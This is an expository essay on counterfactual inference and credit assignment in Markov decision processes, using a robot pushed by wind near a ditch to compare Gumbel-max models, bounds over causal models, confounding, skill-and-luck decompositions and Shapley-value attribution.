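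Oddly, a more detailed record makes the answer uncertain again. If the log shows that the robot fell at step 1, the answer depends on whether the gust in row 1 would also have reached row 2. The inland robot falls with probability 0.2 if the gust certainly would have, and 0 if it certainly would not. For a fall at step 2, the probability ranges from 0 to 0.25. A wind that raises one of these probabilities lowers the other, so their weighted average stays at one in nine.

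The figure of 0.2 for this fall is thus the highest that the transition probabilities allow, so the inland route would have saved the robot with probability at least 0.8. Someone defending the robot's choice of the edge could object that nobody has shown that gusts reach both rows, but if they don't, the choice looks worse.

### The Gumbel-max model

Researchers who want a single figure, for instance to divide the credit for an outcome, have to choose one causal model. A popular choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for counterfactuals. Its equation is:

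S(t+1) = the state *j* with the highest value of log P(*j* | S(t), A(t)) + g(*j*)

P(*j* | S(t), A(t)) is the transition probability. The noise consists of one number g(*j*) for each possible next state, drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution. A program can produce each number by drawing *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log *u*). Each state's score is the logarithm of its transition probability plus g(*j*), and the state with the highest score becomes the next state. Because the noise is Gumbel, each state is chosen with exactly its transition probability.

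To compute a counterfactual, we keep the bonuses and change the probabilities. The bonuses are unknown, but the observed result restricts them. The simplest method is to draw many sets of bonuses and discard every set in which some other state would have won. A faster method relies on the winning score having a standard Gumbel distribution whichever state wins. We draw that score first, draw the other scores conditional on their being lower, and subtract the log-probabilities to recover the bonuses. We then add the log-probabilities for the alternative action to get new scores and see which state wins. Repeating this many times estimates the counterfactual probabilities.

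Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome *i* occurred, and let *p* be the probabilities under the actual action and *p′* those under the alternative. Outcome *j* can replace *i* only if

*p′*(*j*) / *p*(*j*) > *p′*(*i*) / *p*(*i*)

In other words, the alternative action must favour *j* more than it favours what actually happened.

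For example, a program might pick one of four outcomes by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments of length 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and seeing where a random number lands. Say the number lands between 0.25 and 0.5, in the second segment, which gives outcome 2. Under another action, the lengths would be 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the same number would give outcome 3. If the program had put the fourth segment before the third, the number would have given outcome 4 instead. Both orders produce the same probabilities, so we can't use data to choose between them. But stability rules out the change to outcome 3, because outcome 3 has become less likely while outcome 2 is as likely as before.

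The ridge case suggests an objection to the rule, because the answer depends on how the log codes each run. If the codes are "ditch" and "safe", changing lanes leaves both probabilities at 0.5. The change doesn't make "safe" more likely relative to "ditch", so stability requires the robot to fall again, and the counterfactual probability of a fall is 1, as with a sweeping gust. If the log instead uses separate codes for the two ditches, or for the safe ends of the two lanes, the Gumbel-max model gives other answers.

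| Codes in the log | Chance of a fall from the right lane |
|---|---|
| one code for both ditches, one for both safe ends | 1 |
| separate ditches, one code for both safe ends | 2/3 |
| one code for both ditches, separate safe ends | 2/3 |
| separate codes for everything | 1/2 |

The 2/3 comes from the case where the two ditches have separate bonuses and the safe end, shared by both sides, has a single bonus. Because the robot fell on the left, the left ditch must have had a higher bonus than "safe". That leaves three equally likely rankings of the three bonuses, and in two of them the right ditch also ranks above "safe".

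The wind is the same in every row of the table, and only the labels differ. Stability is therefore an unreliable physical assumption. It carries a chance outcome over from one lane to the other when two end states share a name, but a real gust acts on places. With shared names, it excludes the sideways wind and the local gusts, even though both are possible. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test such assumptions and that their approach requires knowing the structural causal model.

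In the ditch example, the Gumbel-max model gets the effect of the wind backwards. The robot on the edge route ended up in row 0 although row 1 was four times as likely, which suggests that row 1 had a low bonus and that an inland robot would therefore have been unlikely to end up there. Under the model, the probability that it would have done so is 1/21, and the probability of an inland fall is 0.2 / 21, or about 1 per cent. But if a gust blew the edge robot out of row 1, the same gust would blow an inland robot into row 1, and the probability of an inland fall would be 20 per cent. Coding the result as "pushed" or "not pushed", instead of by row, raises the model's estimate to 20 per cent.

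Oberst and Sontag use the model for a less demanding purpose, choosing which cases a human expert should review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a new treatment policy on records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. Standard methods rated the new policy above the one used to treat the patients, although it was worse. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the Gumbel-max model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. This was wrong for one such patient, whose full chart showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The mistake came from the missing variables, not from the Gumbel noise, and comparing individual patients exposed it. An arbitrary causal model does limited damage when its counterfactuals are used only to select charts for review, but a finding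 of fault needs a better model.

### Bounds over all compatible models

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible model allows, instead of choosing one model. They start from canonical models, in which each value of the noise is a complete list of what would happen from every state under every action. For the ridge, the four such lists are the first four rows of the table of winds. Every possible wind is a probability distribution over those lists.

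Finding the limits is then an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the probabilities of the lists. They must add up to 1 and reproduce all the transition probabilities. Subject to that, we make the following fraction as small and then as large as possible:

total probability of lists containing both the observed result and the counterfactual one / probability of the observed result

The number of lists grows very fast with the number of states and actions. Three states and one action give 27 lists, but 16 states and four actions give 16 to the power of 64, a number with 78 digits. Lally and colleagues prove that the limits can be calculated without going through the lists, using short formulas that include only the probabilities for the observed state and action and for the alternative. Without further assumptions, these formulas give the limits of 0 and 1 for the ridge.

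Over a long episode, limits that wide at many steps would make the result useless. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and add a second condition, counterfactual monotonicity. It has two parts:

- Observing a result can't make that result less likely in the counterfactual case.
- If a result was possible but did not occur, it can't become more likely in the counterfactual case.

A toy process illustrates the second part. From state 0, it moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it has just moved to state 1. The question is where it would have gone if it had started in state 1, from which it can reach only states 0 and 2.

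| | To state 0 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary transition probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| any compatible model | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| with stability and monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under the Gumbel-max model, the observation favours state 2. Lally and colleagues see no reason for this, because states 0 and 2 were equally likely from the actual starting point and neither occurred. Monotonicity stops either probability from rising, and since the two must add up to 1, both stay the same.

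Monotonicity is persuasive for an abstract process but not for the ditch. A robot on the edge route could have stayed in row 1 and did not, so the second part of monotonicity implies that an inland robot's chance of being in row 1 after the first step is at most its ordinary value of 0.2. Its chance of falling is then at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With an ordinary gust that strikes both rows, the true chance is 0.2, well above that limit. On the ridge, if the two ditches share a code, the first part similarly rules out the sideways wind by raising the lower limit to 0.5. If all the codes are separate, neither stability nor monotonicity applies, and the limits return to 0 and 1.

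Lally and colleagues argue that their assumptions are not overly restrictive because the assumptions narrow the limits only a little. In a highly random grid world, the limits were on average 0.646 wide without assumptions and 0.552 wide with both, and the difference was smaller in the other tests. But the average width doesn't show whether the true model is still inside the limits, and in the ditch example the true model is outside them. The researchers say a user should drop the assumptions where an expert judges them inapplicable, and they provide formulas for that case. For a robot in the wind, one should either drop the assumptions or code results by how far the robot was pushed.

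They also looked for policies that would have improved on a recorded episode even under the least favourable causal model within their limits. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling through, these policies averaged 37.3 under that model, against 2.6 for policies based on Gumbel-max. Policies designed for the worst case should do better in this test, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on a causal model that nobody has checked.

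### Estimated odds

All these limits assume the transition probabilities are known. In practice, people estimate them from a finite log, which adds a second kind of uncertainty. In October 2026, Lally and colleagues extended their method to transition probabilities that are known only to lie within a range.

Suppose a limited logbook shows that the chance of a fall is between 0.30 and 0.42 on the edge route and between 0.02 and 0.07 on the inland route. Dividing the highest inland figure by the lowest edge figure gives the highest possible probability that a robot that fell on the edge route would also have fallen inland, which is 0.07 / 0.30 = 0.23. The investigator can still say that the inland route would have prevented the fall with probability at least 0.77. In general, though, choosing each extreme separately can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1, and most of the mathematics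 in the extension deals with this problem. The resulting limits are exact in all but one type of case, where the lower limit may be somewhat too low.

If the original ranges contain the true transition probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least the same confidence. This guarantee depends on stability and monotonicity, so it would not hold for the rows beside the ditch.

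One experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers took episodes recorded under a poor policy in a grid world and calculated upper and lower limits on the total reward a better policy would have earned in them. Averaged over many episodes, these limits should enclose the better policy's true expected reward of 333.

| Episodes used to estimate the odds | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Width |
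|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| odds known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times more data reduced the width of the range from 215 to 148, but unlimited data would reduce it only to 138. The remaining 138 comes from not knowing the causal model, and more episodes of the same kind can't reduce it.

Lally and colleagues then use the limits to find the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to reach a given expected reward, whichever compatible model is true. In one recorded run, the agent moved into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most of the counterfactual paths, but the agent would not have reached the goal in any of them. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in more than 60 per cent of the paths. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number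 of changes needed, which would lead an engineer to expect a repair to work when it might not.

They describe these minimal changes as a robust counterpart to actual causes. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires a known model and known noise values, whereas this method needs neither. However, it requires an improvement only on average and considers only changes to the agent's actions. At the ditch, it could identify the choice of route as the thing to change, but never the gust.

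### When the record stops being relevant

Evidence about the noise is most useful when the counterfactual path stays close to the real one. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove that, under the Gumbel-max model, the record has no effect on a step if the actual and counterfactual moves have no possible next state in common. The counterfactual probability is then the ordinary transition probability, so an analyst who presents the result as what would have happened in this episode is giving a general forecast.

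Their remedy is to consider only alternative paths that can come back under the record's influence within *k* steps. They say that the record "influences" a counterfactual step if the recorded move and the counterfactual one share at least one possible next state. A small *k* keeps the analysis close to the episode but may exclude every good alternative.

In one test, an agent crossing a 4 by 4 grid entered a deadly square at step 3. The researchers found no improvement with *k* at 6 or below, because every permitted path led back to that square, but a path to the goal became available with *k* at 7 or more. In another test, a simulated epidemic started with one infected person and nine who could catch the disease, and the agent did nothing for seven steps. Without the restriction, the best alternative was to vaccinate the infected person at the start, which in this model removes them from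 the population and ends the epidemic. This is sound advice for any such outbreak, and it doesn't draw on the recorded events of this one.

The restriction guards against passing off a forecast as a counterfactual, but it only checks whether outcomes share labels, which doesn't show whether the lanes shared the same wind. If the ridge log gives every outcome in each lane its own code, Kazemi and colleagues would say that a fall on the left has no influence on the right lane. But if a single gust swept both lanes, the fall would settle what would have happened on the right. The later formulas from Lally and colleagues give limits of 0 and 1 in this situation, so depending on the wind, the record may settle the question or be no help in answering it.

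At step 2 of the ditch example, by contrast, evidence really is lost, because a fall at step 1 gives no information about the second gust. The earlier a robot fails, the more of the alternative journey depends on weather that its record doesn't cover.

### Wind that affects the choice as well

So far, the log has at least given the right odds for each route. Those odds may be wrong if the wind also influences the choice of route, as when operators send robots inland only on the windiest days. In that case, if the log doesn't record the wind, the wind is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the route and the outcome.

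The robot with an accurate forecast for step 1 goes inland if a gust is coming and takes the edge otherwise. Suppose the log records its routes and falls but not its forecasts. When the robot takes the edge, there is never a gust at step 1, so it falls only if one comes at step 2, which has a 20 per cent chance. When it goes inland, a gust at step 1 always pushes it into row 1, so it also falls if a gust comes at step 2. Both routes in the log therefore end in a fall 20 per cent of the time, and an analyst would conclude that the route makes no difference. For a robot sent out regardless of the wind, the chance of a fall is actually 36 per cent on the edge route and 4 per cent on the inland route.

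Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, describe such cases with a confounded Markov decision process, in which the noise that affects the next state also affects the reward and enters the policy equation:

A(t) = policy(S(t), U(t))

In one example, a robot crosses a hallway with small or big steps. When it is unsteady, a hidden random factor determines which size will steady it. One demonstrator always senses the right size, and another always picks the wrong one. For a robot that can't sense the factor, the true value of an unsteady start is 5.0. Standard methods estimate it at 10 from the first demonstrator's records and at −23 from the second's. The hallway is the same in both cases, and collecting more records from either demonstrator would not correct the error.

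Their solution again uses limits. The probability of a result if someone imposes an action is at most

(share of runs with that action × frequency of the result in those runs) + share of runs without that action

The last term covers the runs in which the agent did something else, and it counts the result as occurring in all of them. Leaving that term out gives the lower limit. In the forecasting robot's log, 80 per cent of runs use the edge, so the chance of a fall on that route is between 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36. For the inland route, it is between 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.84. Each range contains the true chance for its route, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the log which route is safer.

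Li and colleagues use upper limits of this kind to guide a learning agent, and test the method in windy grid worlds with pools of lava. One demonstrator takes a long safe route. Another takes a risky shortcut but moves only when the air is still, and the records don't show the wind. An agent that can't sense the wind and relies on value estimates from these records keeps trying the shortcut and getting blown into the lava. With the upper limits, it learns the safe route efficiently.

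This problem often arises from a difference in sensors. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes how training data may come from agents in more controlled settings that could observe things the new agent can't. In a small grid world from *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), only the original agent can sense how strong the wind is. The wind can also affect choices through emotion. In a simulated task from *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022), a human operator tries to balance a pendulum, and the wind both pushes the pendulum and frightens the operator into acting differently.

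A hidden common cause also affects verdicts about single episodes, because the robot's choice becomes evidence about the wind. Suppose the forecasting robot takes the edge and falls. Its choice shows that no gust was coming at step 1, so the gust must have come at step 2. A single gust could not have pushed an inland robot into the ditch, so the inland route would certainly have saved it. An investigator who knew only that the robot had fallen, and not about the forecast, would put the chance of an inland fall at one in nine instead of zero. Buesing and colleagues and Lally and colleagues both assume that there is no hidden common cause, so their methods would miss this.

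An agent can also use its own inclination as evidence, even when it doesn't know what caused it. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) describes two players who repeatedly choose whether to betray each other to the police, in circumstances neither can observe. In one environment, the players' instincts always fit the circumstances, and players who follow them lose nothing. In the other, their instincts are always wrong, and players who follow them lose an average of 2.4 each per round. Experiments that dictate the players' moves give identical results in both environments, and a player who ignores instinct and always betrays loses 1.9 in either. But in the second environment, if both players do the opposite of what they are inclined to do, they lose nothing.

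Dictating the moves removes the link between instinct and circumstances, so the information it provided is lost. The same would happen at the ditch if operators assigned the forecasting robot's routes by coin toss. They would recover the correct odds of 0.36 and 0.04, but they would not learn that the robot's own choice of route reveals whether a gust is coming.

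## Dividing the outcome between choice and chance

The route and the first gust each had a 0.8 probability of being a but-for cause of the fall at step 1, but these probabilities are not shares of the fall. To tell the robot's owner that the choice of route accounts for, say, a third of the damage, an investigator needs a rule that divides the outcome into parts that add up to the right total. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which assign the choice anywhere from 0 to 96 per cent of this fall.

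### Nature as a second agent

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with a lottery. Two people pick their favourite numbers, and one wins. The winner's numbers led to the prize, but any other numbers had the same expected prize, so we call the win luck. To extend this to episodes with many steps, Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as a second agent that takes turns with the robot. The robot picks an action, and then nature picks the next state, using a fixed policy equal to the transition probabilities.

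The derivation uses three standard quantities. The return G is the total reward in an episode. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The skill in an action is its advantage over what the policy achieves on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The luck in nature's move is the difference between the value of the state that followed, s′, and the average value of the states that could have followed:

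B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − average V of the possible next states

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r plus that same average, so the average cancels when we add the two equations (ignoring discounting, which gives later rewards less weight):

A + B = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Now add this up over all the steps. Each step's V(s′) cancels the next step's V(s), the rewards add up to G, and only the value of the starting state is left over:

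G = V(start) + all the A terms + all the B terms

The return is therefore the average return plus skill plus luck.

For the ditch, let a fall carry a penalty of 1, so that the return is −1 for a fall and 0 for a crossing. As the policy behind V, take one that picks either route half the time. Its average return is −(0.36 + 0.04) / 2 = −0.20. Choosing the edge lowers the expected return to −0.36, a change of −0.16, and the gust lowers it to −1, a further change of −0.64:

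−1 = −0.20 − 0.16 − 0.64

A robot that falls at step 2 instead has good luck at first, because surviving step 1 raises its expected return from −0.36 to −0.20. The second gust then lowers it by 0.80, so the robot's total luck is again −0.64. A robot that crosses safely by the edge has luck of +0.36, but its choice of the edge still gives it a skill of −0.16.

The calculation needs only a policy and the transition probabilities, so the uncertainty about the wind on the ridge doesn't affect it. Both lanes there have a fall rate of 0.5, so the choice of lane has zero skill whichever wind is blowing. The drawback is that its skill is zero even if the wind was sideways, when the choice was a but-for cause of the fall, just as picking the winning lottery numbers takes no skill. Skill measures how good a choice was given the odds at the time, and whatever else the choice contributed to this fall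 counts as luck.

Pan and Schölkopf use the decomposition to train agents on records that other policies produced. They tested it on five simplified Atari games. In the games without chance, adding the luck term made no difference, as expected. In the games with chance, agents that accounted for both skill and luck did best, followed by those that accounted only for skill, then those that accounted for neither. The luck term is evidently useful for learning, but a learning test can't establish whether −0.64 is a fair share of a fall.

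### How a baseline can hide the choice

The obvious policy to put behind V is the robot's own. But this robot always takes the edge, so its average return is −0.36 and its choice is no worse than usual:

−1 = −0.36 + 0 − 0.64

The bad choice has vanished into the baseline. If the baseline is a robot that always goes inland, the choice reappears at twice its original size:

−1 = −0.04 − 0.32 − 0.64

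Luck is −0.64 in all three cases because it compares the fall with the odds after the robot had chosen its route. Only the division between average return and skill changes. If the robot had more decisions to make after step 1, luck would also depend on the policy.

An agent's own policy is a sensible baseline during training, when the aim is to find actions better than the agent's usual ones. However, it can't reveal a bad habit that the robot always follows. Someone reviewing the robot's design needs a baseline from outside the robot's own policy, such as the inland route or another manufacturer's robot.

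### Averaging over the order

Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition follows the order of events, introducing the choice first and then the gust. An investigator could also introduce the gust first. The table gives the probability of a fall for each combination of route and wind at step 1, with the usual 0.2 chance of a gust at step 2.

| | No gust at step 1 | Average wind at step 1 | Gust at step 1 |
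|---|---|---|---|
| Inland route | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Edge route | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 |

The probability of a fall is 0.04 on the inland route in average wind. Switching to the edge adds 0.32, and the gust then adds 0.64. If the gust is counted first, it adds 0.16, and switching to the edge then adds 0.80. The choice of route therefore contributes either 0.32 or 0.80 to the same fall, depending on the order.

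In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a group among its members by averaging over all the orders in which they could have joined. Written for n causal factors, the Shapley value of factor i is:

share of i = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the probability of a fall when the factors in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors, there are only two orders to average:

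choice: (0.32 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.56

gust: (0.64 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.40

The remaining 0.04 is background risk, which an inland robot runs in average wind.

If the baseline is instead the inland route with no gust at step 1, the starting probability is 0. Either factor adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so each gets 0.5, with nothing left over. The gust's share is smaller against average wind because that baseline already includes some gusts, just as it included the robot's habit.

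*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) restates, for several agents, a 1985 theorem that supports dividing the outcome this way. Shapley's rule is the only one under which the shares add up to the total, a factor that changes nothing gets nothing, factors that contribute equally get equal shares, and each factor's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they rise.

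The requirement of equal shares matters most in the ditch example. Compared with a calm first step, the edge alone adds 0.2 and the gust alone adds 0.2. The other 0.6 arises only when the two combine, and the rule divides it equally between them. That is a reasonable convention for business partners dividing a profit, but the physics of the wind and the robot doesn't require it.

Shapley values also don't reflect timing unless the outcome includes it. Suppose a second gust comes when the robot is already in the ditch, and an investigator counts it as a third factor, with calm air as the baseline for both gusts. Any two of the three factors are enough for a fall, so each gets a one-third share, even though the second gust came after the fall. If the outcome is "a fall at step 1", the route and the first gust each get half and the second gust gets zero.

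### Five answers about one fall

| Rule | Baseline | Background | Choice | Wind | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill and luck | either route, half the time | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | Was the edge worse than a random pick? |
| skill and luck | always the edge | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | Did the robot do worse than it usually does? |
| skill and luck | always inland | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | How much risk did the choice add when the robot made it? |
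| Shapley | inland, average wind | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.40 | What turned a 4 per cent risk into a fall, if neither factor takes priority? |
| Shapley | inland, no gust at step 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | How does this fall differ from an inland trip with a calm start? |

All five rows are correct. A manufacturer could quote the second and an insurer the fourth, so "the choice accounts for 56 per cent" means very little unless the speaker names the baseline and the rule.

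Some baselines still suit a purpose better than others. The third row is the best guide to how the robot should choose next time, because it uses only what could be known before the gust. For a dispute about this fall, average wind seems a fairer baseline than calm air, since the robot could have taken the inland route but could not have chosen calm air. Calm air is the right comparison for an operator considering a windbreak.

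### Sharing credit among many actions

The robot at the ditch makes one decision, but most agents make many, and the reward may come long after the decision that earned it. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats every action in an episode as a factor. Its program replaces some of the actions with ones from a baseline policy, reruns the episode and compares the returns. The Shapley values of the actions add up to the actual return minus the return when the baseline policy makes every decision, with no separate share for chance.

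They set four requirements for a method of this kind:

- Admissibility: an action that did not cause the outcome gets no credit.
- Power: an action that did cause it gets some credit, positive or negative.
- Normality: of two actions with the same effect, the one whose alternatives are more probable under the baseline policy gets more credit.
- Effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

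Li and colleagues offer a proof that Shapley values meet all four, but the part about power has a gap. They show that at least one of an action's contributions is non-zero, then assume that the average must be too. Suppose a robot whose policy is always to turn left reaches its goal after two left turns. Two right turns would also have got it there, but one of each would not. The baseline policy is always to turn right. If only one of the turns had been changed to a right, the robot would have missed the goal, so each left turn was a but-for cause of its success. But each turn contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, which makes its Shapley value zero, so a share of zero doesn't prove that an action had no effect.

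Their main test, SkillLuck, has 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action takes the agent to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward whatever the agent does. The final action should get no credit on the luck branch, and the first action should get more credit when it leads to a win by skill than when it leads to the coin toss. Of the methods the researchers compared, only theirs assigned credit correctly in both cases. Measuring each action by its advantage gives the final action the right credit. But under a random policy both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the first action has zero advantage whichever branch it leads to.

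They then trained agents with each method. When the rewards contained no extra noise, several older methods did as well as theirs or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, theirs did best. In a simpler test, only the first of 100 actions mattered. The correct choice raised the average final reward from 0 to 1, but noise of standard deviation 10 made that difference almost undetectable. Their method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58 per cent for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO, two widely used learning algorithms. It needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO but simulated each one twice, so it used half as much simulation in total. In another test, the full reward came only after a chain of correct actions. The performance of every other method had collapsed by a chain length of 15, though here the new method used more simulation in total.

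A demonstration with a small maze confirms how much the baseline matters. An agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline is random actions, credit is spread almost evenly, because nearly every step had to be right. If the baseline walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, opening the door and the first-room steps that the baseline would have got wrong share the credit equally.

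### New weather or the same weather

Anyone who reruns an episode with different actions must decide what the weather does in the rerun. Li and colleagues reuse the recorded result of a step if the rerun is in the same state and takes the same action. If either differs, their program draws a new result. In effect, they assume that the noise is independent for every combination of state and action, like the local gusts on the ridge. As they point out in defense of this assumption, any Markov decision process can be written in this form without changing which policy is best, so the assumption is adequate for training.

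If the baseline is the inland route, the rerun at the ditch gets new weather and ends in a fall with probability 0.04, so the choice of the edge gets a share of 0.96. With the same gust in both rows, the probability of a fall is 0.2 and the share should be 0.80, so redrawing the weather attributes too much of the fall to the choice.

The rule does even worse with actions that have no effect. Suppose the robot switches on a lamp as it sets off along the edge, and the baseline robot takes the same route with its lamp off. Because the actions differ, the program draws new weather. The robot without the lamp falls with probability 0.36, so the lamp gets a share of 0.64 in the fall. When the robot crosses safely, the lamp gets credit of +0.36, and its average over all episodes is 0.36 × (−0.64) + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0. A learner that averages over many episodes will correctly conclude that the lamp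 is useless, but an investigator who applies the rule to one fall would blame the lamp for most of what the wind did. This technically doesn't violate admissibility, because switching on the lamp does change the weather in a model with separate noise for every action.

The rule doesn't fit one of the researchers' own examples either. In it, a coin toss adds 100 or nothing to the return, and the agent's action adds 1 or nothing. They always credit the action with 1, which is right if the same coin toss applies to both actions. But their simulation procedure redraws a reward when the action changes, so the credit would be 1, 101 or −99. They do list as limitations that the method excludes correlated noise and needs a simulator.

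In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) keep the noise the same when they replay an event with a different choice. An ordinary world model, such as one for driving, generates a whole new future for each alternative. Their counterfactual world model also takes in what actually happened and predicts how it would have changed, a process they compare to editing. In training, they subtract the returns of these replays from the actual return. For a fall at step 1 and an inland replay in the same wind, the average difference is −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8. For the lamp, the difference is zero because the robot falls with or without it.

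Kim and colleagues find that these models are easier to learn than ordinary ones, and produce better policies, when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of actions. They build the models in two ways. The first trains on pairs of runs that share the same noise, which usually requires a simulator. The second starts with an ordinary world model and works backwards from the recorded result to the noise that would have produced it. It needs no pairs, but at best it gives the counterfactuals of only one of the causal models that fit the transition probabilities. Kim and colleagues accept this because any such model gives the right training signal on average. But to judge what caused one particular fall, reusing the same noise helps only if the model also represents the wind correctly.

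### Giving the noise its own share

The methods for long episodes divide credit among actions. Engineers who monitor factories, computer networks or rivers often need the opposite, a division among disturbances. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, first score how surprising an outcome is:

score = −log (probability of an outcome at least as extreme)

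Once we know the values of all the noise variables, the outcome is certain, so no surprise remains. Shapley values divide the score among the noise variables according to how much learning each one raises the probability of the outcome.

Suppose the robot always takes the edge, and the gauge shows a gust at step 1 and calm air at step 2. The probability of a fall was 0.36, so the score is −log 0.36 = 1.022, using natural logarithms. Learning about the gust alone makes the fall certain, while learning about the later calm alone lowers its probability to 0.2. Averaged over both orders, the gust's share is 1.316 and the calm's share is −0.294. Janzing and colleagues consider negative shares sensible because a value at one point can make the final outcome less extreme than it would otherwise be.

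The robot's choice gets nothing, because its policy involves no chance. If the robot had tossed a coin to choose its route, the coin would have its own noise variable. With the wind at step 2 left unknown, the score would then be 1.61, of which the coin would get 0.55 and the gust 1.06. So a robot that always takes the dangerous route gets no share of the fall, while one that takes it half the time gets a third. This division makes sense as an account of what was unusual about the episode, but not as a judgement of the robot.

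Janzing and colleagues illustrate the idea of surprise with three rivers in northern England that join just above a measuring station. On 16 March 2019, the flow there was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean. It was only 2.39 standard deviations from what a simple linear model predicted using the flow at upstream stations, so the upstream flow explained most of the extreme reading. In simulations with 190 random causal graphs, scores that took a variable's direct causes into account were consistently better at finding where the researchers had introduced a disturbance. The river model leaves out rain, which feeds all three rivers, so its noise variables aren't independent.

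These scores assume that the equations from normal times still hold, but sometimes the equations have changed. Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, compare a normal period with an incident and assign separate shares of the difference to changed equations and changed noise. Suppose that last month the robots went inland and gusts had a probability of 0.2. This month a new policy sends them along the edge, and gusts have a probability of 0.3. Falls rose from 4 to 51 per cent. The new policy alone would have raised them to 36 per cent, and the windier weather alone to 9 per cent. By Shapley's rule, the policy accounts for 37 of the 47 extra percentage points and the wind for 10.

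That division explains why falls have become more common, not why a particular fall happened. Takada and Shingaki also define a version for single events and prove that its shares, averaged over the events of the incident period, equal the shares for the whole period. They treat equations and noise separately because the two can have opposite effects in the same component. A changed equation may lower the alarm score while changed noise raises it, and a combined figure could hide a component whose repair would stop the alarm.

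Calculating Shapley values is slow because every extra factor doubles the number of combinations. For linear equations and common types of alarm score, Takada and Shingaki have an exact method whose running time grows only with the fourth power of the number of variables. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) avoids the combinations by moving the noise gradually from a normal reference value to the observed one and adding up each variable's effect on the score along the way. This method handles non-linear equations, and it was faster and more accurate than existing methods on data from cloud services and supply chains. It requires effects that change smoothly, so it would suit a wind speed better than a gust that either occurs or doesn't. The reference value is another baseline, and the method averages over many normal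 values to avoid depending on a single one.

### Effects that pass through later decisions

In a long episode, an early action can affect the outcome by changing the surroundings or by changing what agents do next. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two effects. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. At step 10 the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. With vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

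Triantafyllou and colleagues measure the part of this effect that passes through the agents by leaving the treatment at step 10 unchanged but having the AI and the clinician act afterwards as they would have if it had changed. This raises the probability of success by 0.374, or 45.6 per cent of the total effect. The other 0.446, or 54.4 per cent, passes through the patient's state. They calculate it as how much of the total gain would be lost if the later decisions changed but the new treatment never reached the patient.

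The second part can't simply be measured by changing the treatment and keeping all later decisions as recorded, because that figure and the first part generally don't add up to the total effect. In a variant of the ditch example, the robot can steer back from row 1 to row 2 before the second step. Suppose it took the original route and fell at step 1. On the inland route, the gust would have pushed it into row 1, and it would have steered back and crossed safely whatever the wind did next, so the total effect of going inland is 1. Steering alone doesn't help a robot that is already in the ditch, so the part through later actions is 0. Going inland without steering back saves the robot with probability 0.8. The two measurements add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 comes from combining the better route with the steering.

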